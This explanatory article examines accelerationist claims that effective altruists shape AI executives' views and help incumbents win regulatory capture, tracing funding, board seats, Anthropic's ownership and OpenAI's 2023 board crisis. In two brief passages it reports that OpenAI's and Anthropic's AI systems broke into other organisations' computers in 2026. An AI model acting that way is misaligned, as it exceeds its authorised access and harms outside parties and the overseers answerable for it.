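# Effective Altruists, Accelerationists and AI Companies: The Claims of Influence over Executives and Regulatory Capture

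## What do accelerationists claim about effective altruists and AI companies?

Accelerationists in the technology industry argue that a small network of effective altruists and other safety advocates has shaped what the heads of the leading AI companies believe, and that the rules this network wants would protect those companies from competitors. Pseudonymous Twitter accounts began making this argument in 2022. By 2025, the White House's AI adviser was making a version of it against Anthropic. Anthropic rejects the argument, and critics on the left reply that both sides of the dispute serve the same industry.

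### Two movements and a few companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both movements, recounts in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that EA took shape around 2009 and at first dealt only with global poverty. Most of its leading figures and grant-makers later turned towards the far future. They reasoned that if humanity survives, most people who will ever live have not yet been born, so anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should care most about whether those people get to exist and live well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability or better across most tasks, could secure that future or destroy it. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore became a priority for part of the movement,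 while other members kept working on poverty and animal welfare. The worry about AI also had an older source in groups such as the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had begun to mix with the charity-minded wing in the late 2000s.

Safety advocates are people and organisations that campaign for measures against severe AI risks. Many, but not all, have ties to EA.

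Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want many competing parties to develop AI as fast as possible, and oppose regulating it. An account named Beff Jezos introduced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, and its founders were hostile to effective altruists (EAs) early on. In an online conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), Jezos recalled how the founders met: "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety."

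"Accelerationists" here means adherents of e/acc, together with the investors and officials who share its opposition to AI safety regulation, whether or not they use the label. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which Beff Jezos posted in his newsletter in July 2022, offers a theory behind that opposition. It starts from thermodynamics, claiming that life persists by capturing energy, that physical law favours arrangements of matter that capture more of it, and that capitalism is one such arrangement. Its political argument uses Fisher's theorem from population genetics, which says that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. The notes argue that regulation suppresses variety and so slows adaptation. The physics is loose, and Fisher's theorem, which describes heritable traits under selection, doesn't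 show that whatever a market selects is good for the public. But the conclusion that many competing developers are safer than a few doesn't depend on the physics, and people who have never read the notes hold it too.

The dispute concerns OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other frontier companies, which train the most capable models. People at these companies feared concentrated control of AI before e/acc existed. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. They did so because they feared that Google's lead in AI, after it bought DeepMind, would grow into a monopoly, according to *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023).

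### Guillaume Verdon's argument

In December 2023 Forbes identified the man behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware. He set out his case that month in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

Verdon wants control over AI spread out, much as engineers spread out information in a quantum computer. The computer's components pick up errors from ambient noise and cosmic radiation, so engineers store each piece of information across many of them to keep a single fault from destroying it. People, he said, "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", and where a few people control many parts of a system, corrupting those few corrupts the whole. His example was OpenAI, where by his account a couple of board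 members had nearly brought down the organisation a few weeks earlier.

Verdon explains later in the interview, while discussing hardware, that spreading information out helps only if each component is good enough. Below a certain quality, extra components add more errors than they remove. His analogy has the same condition. Whether many AI developers are safer than a few depends on how reliable each one is and how much damage one failure can do. If a single developer's mistake could harm everyone, having more developers makes that mistake more likely. Verdon's disagreement with the safety advocates depends mainly on these two questions, and his error-correction argument assumes answers to them.

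Verdon then says that incumbents, the companies already established in the market, write heavy-handed regulations that serve them "to achieve regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is the making or enforcement of rules to benefit a special interest, often the regulated industry, at the public's expense. He names no rule that an incumbent drafted. His closest example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which he describes as a step towards government control of open models and registration of computing hardware. He worries that such obstacles would discourage amateurs who might later make important discoveries, including discoveries about safety.

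He says large companies and the government have aligned interests, and his greatest fear is that if the two get too close, they could form "some sort of government backed AI cartel" with a monopoly on the technology. He thinks some leaders of big technology companies are good people, but that a centralised structure becomes a target for whoever wants to take it over next. He also calls safety "the perfect cover" for central control, though he says only that this justification could become corrupt, not that it is corrupt now.

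Verdon accepts more oversight than his reputation suggests. Fridman read him four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers: access for independent auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory safety measures once a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected third-party auditing firms to appear without a mandate, because customers would want proof that a product is reliable. He called the fixed share of research budgets arbitrary and did not directly answer the proposal for mandatory safety measures. So he objects less to audits or liability than to the state requiring them.

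Fridman pointed out that buyers often have poor information and that bad actors manipulate markets. Verdon answered that this is why free speech and the free flow of information matter. His reply is incomplete, because a customer who demands an audit wants to know whether the product works for them and may care little about a danger that would fall mainly on strangers. Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what it can afford.

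Markets can also concentrate without any help from regulators. Verdon concedes that current training methods favour centralisation because they need dense computing power and large stores of data, and he worries about how much of the hardware supply depends on Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. His remedy is competition plus open-weight models, which others can run and modify because their developers publish the trained parameters. He argues that if those models trail the leaders only slightly, no leader can dominate the market. He has a commercial stake in this argument, as Extropic is trying to build an alternative to the dominant hardware, though that doesn't make it wrong. Because scale would have produced concentration anyway, pointing to a concentrated industry proves little about regulation. Anyone who blames safety rules has to show that the rules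 add to that concentration.

### Takeover or cover

Two stories about effective altruists and AI companies circulate together, often from the same people, and they are not the same story.

One accelerationist claim is that effective altruists take over AI companies and put their beliefs ahead of the companies' commercial interests. During the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, Jezos posted a three-step summary of what he said had always been the plan of effective altruists and "doomers": "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." Lichtenberg reported that he also advised his readers to make sure their own boards were friendly to e/acc.

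In the other version, companies use believers to serve their own commercial interests. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made this claim in an essay the firm published in June 2023. Borrowing the economists' tale of Baptists and bootleggers, he wrote that self-interested businesses use reformers as cover, even when the reformers are sincere and even when they are right.

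The difference shows when belief and profit conflict.

| Situation | Believers run the company | The company uses believers as cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A precaution costs the company sales and costs rivals nothing | The company takes it anyway | The company skips it, or announces it and then waters it down |
| A proposed rule would hit the company harder than new entrants | The company supports the rule | The company opposes it or lobbies for an exemption |
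| The believers lose their jobs or board seats | Policy changes with them | Policy stays much as it was |
| Safety talk becomes politically costly | The company keeps asking for rules | The company drops the subject |

Much of what AI companies do is consistent with both sincere fear and commercial self-interest. A company that asks Congress to license large models may sincerely fear them, and may also see an advantage in a licence that it can afford and a start-up can't. Collecting more cases like this won't show which motive explains the company's conduct. The useful evidence comes from decisions where caution put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Even then, the answer may still differ between companies, or change over time for the same company.

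The two claims also imply different remedies. Jezos recommended changing the board, which is what an investor should do if believers have taken over. But if companies are using believers, a new board would keep asking for the same profitable rules, so the remedy is to stop the rules.

Verdon has given more than one version of the claim. A few weeks after the post about infiltration, he told Fridman that the "doomer-ism mindset" may have been instrumental to incumbents who wanted regulatory capture, which is the cover-story version. Near the end of the same interview he offered a third version, in which effective altruists themselves use altruism as a cover. He said EA had begun as a healthy community and then became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital".

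David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI "czar", has also shifted his position. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a long statement disputing what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic, the company he had attacked hardest, might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out future competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan outlet that agrees with his criticism. He still objected to the policy itself, describing it as a regime in which companies need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips abroad.

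### Three claims and what would test them

Underneath the two stories are three separate claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The influence claim is that a small group of safety advocates shapes the views and decisions of AI executives. Verdon says outright that effective altruists "have real power" and influence governments and most AI organisations. Evidence for the claim would include an executive changing position after dealing with advocates, or a costly decision that followed an advocate's request and that ordinary business reasons don't explain. The claim would be weaker if executives had held their views before they met any advocates, or if they overruled the advocates whenever serious money was at stake. Grants, friendships and board seats show only that someone had an opportunity to persuade. We would expect the same ties without any persuasion if people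 who already feared AI had both joined EA and gone to work at AI companies.

Verdon's evidence is weak by this standard. He said that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI", but the directors whom press accounts linked to EA had already lost their seats. He was guessing when he said that effective altruists would have some control over Anthropic too. He also said that many AI executives "really cared what our community thought" about any move they might make, so accelerationists had some influence themselves, if an executive's concern for a group's opinion counts as influence.

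The capture claim is that the safety movement, knowingly or not, helps incumbents obtain rules that keep competitors out. The claim could therefore be true even if the advocates are sincere, and the companies' greed alone would not prove it. Supporting it takes evidence both that the rules cost entrants more, relative to their size, than they cost incumbents, and that incumbents lobbied for them. Rules that exempt small developers would count against it, as would a record of incumbents fighting the rules that advocates want most. By definition, capture also requires a loss to the public, so a safety rule that raises the cost of entry and pleases an incumbent could still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. People who think the danger is imaginary will see any such rule as capture, so part of this dispute is about how large the risk is, which lobbying records cannot settle.

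Andreessen has made the capture claim bluntly. In a podcast interview that Confino (2023) covered in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, he said that big companies "want a government-protected cartel", with compliance so heavy that nobody could enter the business without fleets of lawyers. He said they were lobbying for protection from open-source developers as well as start-ups. His firm's spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant. Andreessen had interests on more than one side, since his firm invests in start-ups and he was then a director of Meta, a very large company that publishes open models.

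Advocates of open-weight models have their own reason to make this claim, one that doesn't depend on any theory about effective altruists. A developer who gives away a model's parameters may have no revenue to pay compliance staff, and can't recall the copies if a regulator later orders a change. A rule written for closed commercial products could shut such a developer out even if all its supporters meant well. Verdon was still emphasizing this part of his case a year after the Fridman interview, when he argued in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* that AGI should stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

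Accelerationists claim that safety advocates have more influence than accelerationists do. A list of one side's donors or allies cannot establish this. Testing it requires counting the same things for both sides, such as money, staff and public office, and then looking at whose preferred policies governments adopted. The date also matters, because opposite assessments made two years apart can both be roughly right. In June 2023 Andreessen complained that "hysterics" had "a much bigger voice" than calmer people in Washington, Brussels and other capitals, as Fortune (2023) reported, and at the time Altman was urging Congress to regulate AI. Two years later Sacks held a White House post, President Trump was considering an order to punish states that passed their own AI rules, and Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, a commentary by an opponent, placed Washington's AI policy "in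 the hands of accelerationists".

A related accusation, about public opinion, is easy to confuse with these three. In November 2025 Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a few donors in the EA movement. Even if the map is accurate, it doesn't show what any AI executive believes, or that the donors caused distrust that people might have had anyway.

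### Critics who reject both movements

Some of the sharpest criticism of EA comes from writers who are equally critical of e/acc. Torres calls the disagreement between the two movements a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would place them about an inch apart, and both some three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Both movements want civilisation to grow as large as possible and spread into space, both expect AGI to make this possible, and both are open to non-biological successors. They disagree about how dangerous AGI is and whether governments or markets should handle the danger. AI policy depends on those two questions, so the movements' shared vision of the far future matters less to a legislator than Torres implies. It does explain why the two camps share so many acquaintances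 and so much vocabulary.

Molly White, who writes about the technology industry, makes a more economic argument in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She argues that effective altruism and accelerationism can each justify almost anything an adherent wants to do, and that both suit people who are getting rich. Talk of extinction on one side and miracle cures on the other, she says, draws attention away from hidden labour, biased systems and the rights of artists. In effect, she treats the accelerationists' talk of progress as a cover story too, for investors who want no rules at all.

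The two critics differ on whether ideas influence what companies do. White regards both philosophies as better suited to justifying wealthy people's choices after the fact than to guiding them. If executives do use them that way, the influence claim reverses cause and effect. Torres holds that a wider family of beliefs, which includes both movements, started the race to build AGI. That would be a major influence, but accelerationists do not complain about it because it would have made AI arrive sooner.

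Many people whom their opponents call effective altruists or accelerationists reject the label, and neither movement has a membership roll to settle who belongs. White notes that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists, and Truthdig's essay uses the term "longtermists" instead for the part of EA that worries about AGI. Much of the press cast Altman as the accelerationist in the OpenAI crisis, but Torres places him partly in the safety camp. Lichtenberg describes Musk as the leader of the doomers, while Verdon considers himself closely aligned with Musk on the need for rival AI developers. Weiss-Blatt names Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as one of a few EA donors behind the campaign for regulation, but Verdon told Fridman that Buterin had recently written his own variant of e/acc.

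## How are effective altruists connected to the people who run AI companies?

Effective altruists' ties to AI companies are mostly on the public record and vary widely by company. Anthropic has by far the most. OpenAI gave a board seat to the head of an EA grant-maker in 2017. The founders of Google DeepMind knew people who feared AI before EA took up the subject. Meta, xAI and Microsoft have only slight ties.

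A tie can show that someone had access to an executive, that the two shared assumptions, or that one of them stood to gain from the company's success. None of these is enough for control, which means being able to make a decision, block it or dismiss whoever makes it. At a company, that power usually depends on votes and board seats.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already thought advanced AI could be dangerous, and in 2011 he told the online forum LessWrong that it was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis both gave talks at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor in DeepMind.

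Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, also invested early. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he came to believe around 2008 that AI could threaten humanity's future. He later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on such risks. He told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he tries to invest in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people.

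Legg's worry counts against the influence claim, because he held it before EA had turned to AI and before he had a company to run. But he moved in the same small circles that later fed into EA, so his judgement was not clearly independent. The shared fear did not bring control of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the outside investors sold their stakes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had turned them down.

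### OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its then executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to EA. Under the arrangement he joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

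Open Philanthropy's page about its grant to OpenAI is the best documentary evidence that EA donors sought influence. It says the main benefit should come from the partnership, not the money, and that close involvement with a leading AI organisation would help reduce risks. The page also discloses conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

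The grant was a significant part of OpenAI's funding at the time. The company said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which makes Open Philanthropy's share roughly a fifth. But as one director, Karnofsky could not decide a board vote alone. While he was on the board, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, far more than the grant. Board votes are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether he argued against either step.

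Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei had co-founded a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Tasha McCauley, another director, had been a trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both women lost their seats after the board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026).

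### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Much of the money behind AI safety work came from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook, now Meta. But he left in 2008, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through special shares. A more recent link to Meta is Alexandr Wang, who began leading its AI work in 2025. Earlier that year, he co-wrote a paper on superintelligence strategy with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

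Hendrycks also became a safety adviser to xAI, for a salary of one dollar, when Musk announced the company in 2023. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and in March 2023 he signed its open letter asking AI developers to pause. He announced xAI less than four months later, so any influence the letter's organisers had over him did not stop him from starting an AI company.

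Suleyman has been Microsoft's AI chief since 2024, which links the company to DeepMind more than to EA. No EA funder is known to have held a board seat or special investor rights at any of these three companies.

### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that many had a background in EA. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* recounts that Dario Amodei and co-founder Jared Kaplan got to know each other as doctoral students, on a car journey they spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

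Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei matters to governance because he helped run one of the largest funders of AI safety work until 2023, while she was president of Anthropic, and has worked on Anthropic's safety policies since January 2025. Their household has a financial interest in the company, as her shares were worth about $20 billion at the price of its stock-market listing.

Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, the $124 million Series A of May 2021, names Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz, Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as other participants. Some accounts instead say Moskovitz led the round. CzechCrunch puts the company's value in that round at $623 million. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* says that Tallinn and Dario Amodei moved in overlapping EA circles and that Tallinn knew the company through networks of donors who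 shared his fears.

These investors backed Anthropic before it had a product to sell, and some of them got more than shares. Moskovitz attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, held a full board seat until 2024. He was one of several directors, but his vote made the seat a stronger tie than a friendship or a grant.

Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of EA's largest donors, led Anthropic's next funding round, a $580 million investment in April 2022. FTX contributed $500 million, for a stake that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at roughly 8%. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had noticed enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. If so, the largest EA-linked investment in Anthropic's history gave the investor no formal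 say in the company.

FTX collapsed later in 2022, and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. Augment's lower figure of $884 million covers only the first of two sales. CzechCrunch's *Miliony dolarů pro zaměstnance, jackpot pro investory* reports that the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani was one of the buyers. Commentary that still counts FTX among Anthropic's backers describes a connection that ended in 2024.

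### Who owns Anthropic and who controls it

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and sold its shares at $83 each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describe its prospectus in detail. Under the structure set out there, ownership of the company is unusually separate from control of it.

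| Holder | Financial stake at the listing price | Formal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seven co-founders | About 1.4% each, worth some $20 billion | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a jointly held company called Founder LLC |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Amazon and Google | More than $100 billion each | Little; strategic partners mostly hold shares without ordinary votes |
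| Jaan Tallinn | About 1%, or $15.6 billion by Forbes's estimate | No special rights reported |
| The nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | Undisclosed, but worth billions | No special rights reported |

Founder LLC owns a single share that carries the 50.1%, and its members decide by majority how to vote it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can therefore settle a shareholder vote. The members besides the Amodeis and Kaplan are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Karnofsky is not a member.

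No outside donor can outvote this group, so the claim that effective altruists control Anthropic must be about the founders or the trust. If the founders run the company on beliefs they share with effective altruists, that is important, but it is different from an outside network directing the company's executives. Guillaume Verdon's guess that effective altruists would have some control over Anthropic could refer to either.

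The trust had a strong EA presence when Anthropic announced its first five members in 2023. Zach Robinson was running the American arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for EA projects, and soon became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell. Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported. The other two were Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND.

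Of the trust's members in 2023, only Shah remained in October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the members at that point as Shah, the chair; Stubbs; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. An accusation that EA people dominate the trust would have been fair in 2023 but was out of date by October 2026.

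Cuéllar's move raises a different doubt about the trust. A trustee who might later want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people running it, even though trustees hold no financial stake in the company and Kahn describes them as independent of its managers and investors.

The directors do not look like a group of effective altruists either. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, and he is now the lead independent director. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's first White House.

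The trustees can replace most of the board, but NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces and neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a model for more safety tests.

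### Pledges and conflicts of interest

All seven Anthropic founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund for charitable purposes. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders' promises are voluntary and can be withdrawn.

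The pledge is decent evidence against simple greed, but it doesn't remove the founders' conflict of interest. Each founder who honors it would still keep about $4 billion, a fifth of $20 billion. They also have a reason to care about the value of the four-fifths they give away, because a higher share price means more money for causes they believe in. A founder who sincerely wants to do good with that money could still talk themselves into a risky product launch.

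It is harder to say how many of Anthropic's employees are effective altruists. In a hostile commentary, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) describes the newly rich staff as committed effective altruists, people who are "hiding in plain sight", or people who are at least curious about the movement. Almost anyone could fit one of those categories, and nobody could prove that they don't. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, says more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed a pledge run by Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, to give away at least a tenth of their income. That is equivalent to around 1% of the company's staff of about 5,300. However, plenty of people sympathise with EA without signing, and early or senior employees may be over-represented among those who did.

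Anthropic's leaders play down the connection. When Steven Levy profiled the company for Wired in 2025, Daniela Amodei told him that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term, which she thought was somewhat outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it wasn't a theme of the organisation. Both may well be describing how they see themselves, but Amodei's answer leaves out important connections. Her husband co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic's first trustees came largely from effective altruist circles.

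Tallinn speaks more openly about the contradiction. CzechCrunch quotes his remark to The Wall Street Journal that it is great to have a company so focused on safety, but that funding one also spreads the technology he fears. He invested roughly $60 million in Anthropic over two rounds, and at the listing price his stake was worth about 260 times that. He cannot sell yet because early shareholders must wait several months. His warnings about AI long predate the investment, so it cannot explain them. But it gives him a stake in how governments and the public treat Anthropic compared with its competitors, which is a reason for caution about his views on that subject.

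Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman told The New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally from selling them. He declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer addresses the charge of personal enrichment, but an indirect conflict of interest may remain. If the nonprofit later funds groups that campaign on AI policy, those groups' budgets will depend partly on Anthropic's share price. Outsiders can't check for such a conflict until someone discloses the nonprofit's name and what it funds.

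Some people with ties to Anthropic have also turned against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories of a statement against the company included Nobel and Turing prize winners and the accelerationist Beff Jezos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

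Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He had invested in Anthropic from the start and sat in on its board meetings. On the day Anthropic went public, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. He may have made the same request in private many times. His decision to make it through a newspaper suggests that his early investment no longer gives him much influence.

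## Have safety advocates changed what AI executives think and do?

Safety advocates helped make several AI executives afraid of the technology, in some cases before those executives ran AI companies. There is much less evidence that advocates have directed what the companies do. Accelerationists' main example is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, but the directors acted mostly on complaints about his honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in the summer of 2026, shortly after their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

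### What executives say they believe

On 30 May 2023 Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories listed in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, also signed, as did Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott. The organisers pointed out in *Statement on AI Extinction* that no Meta executive had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

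The executives gave up very little by signing. The sentence they signed contains no rule, deadline or request to any company, and a warning that a product might end the world also advertises the product's power. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy.

The journalist Garrison Lovely tested that theory in late 2024 by collecting what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helped the industry, they should have joined in, but most had dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found only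 one current head of a Big Tech company, Elon Musk, who said outright that AI might wipe out humanity.

Lovely's comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose interests differ from Nvidia's. A start-up that sells little except its models may gain if they seem dangerous, while a company that sells chips or advertising has more to lose from frightened lawmakers. Zuckerberg seems to have considered this risk by 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk that year to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

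Executives' statements from before they had an AI model to sell are more informative. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the same post he recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that many effective altruists had read. Musk had recommended it on Twitter the previous August. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had got many people interested in AGI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

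Safety advocates did change what some executives thought, but not really in the way accelerationists complain about. Altman and Musk accepted that AGI was possible, dangerous and enormously important, and concluded that they should build it.

By autumn 2026 most of these executives still held the positions they had taken in 2023. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis had said at the World Economic Forum in January that a slightly slower pace would be good, though companies would have to coordinate. Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Huang had complained on a podcast in January that respected people were doing damage with a "doomer narrative".

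Altman has changed his position on AI's risks the most, and has done so twice. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't expect humanity to go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback of AI he specified was upheaval in the job market. He became cautious again in 2026, after OpenAI's systems had attacked another company. The growth of OpenAI's business and then its accidents explain these changes better than pressure from safety advocates, which continued the whole time.

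Musk's warnings are hard to interpret because he competes with OpenAI. When his lawsuit against the company came to trial in 2026, he presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

### How the board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members at the start of November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, worked at the company. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of these three owned shares in the company. The board oversaw a non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business, so its duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AGI benefit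 all of humanity.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, for Musk's lawsuit, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. A forum user later posted the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures produced one. After he described his concerns to the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent the directors a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

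On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its oversight. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned in solidarity with Altman.

The announcement gave no example of what Altman had concealed, so investors and accelerationists supplied their own explanation. Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", according to Fortune (2023). David Sacks wanted Altman to return, founders and investors "who have skin in the game" to replace the directors, and the non-profit to become an ordinary company, according to Lichtenberg.

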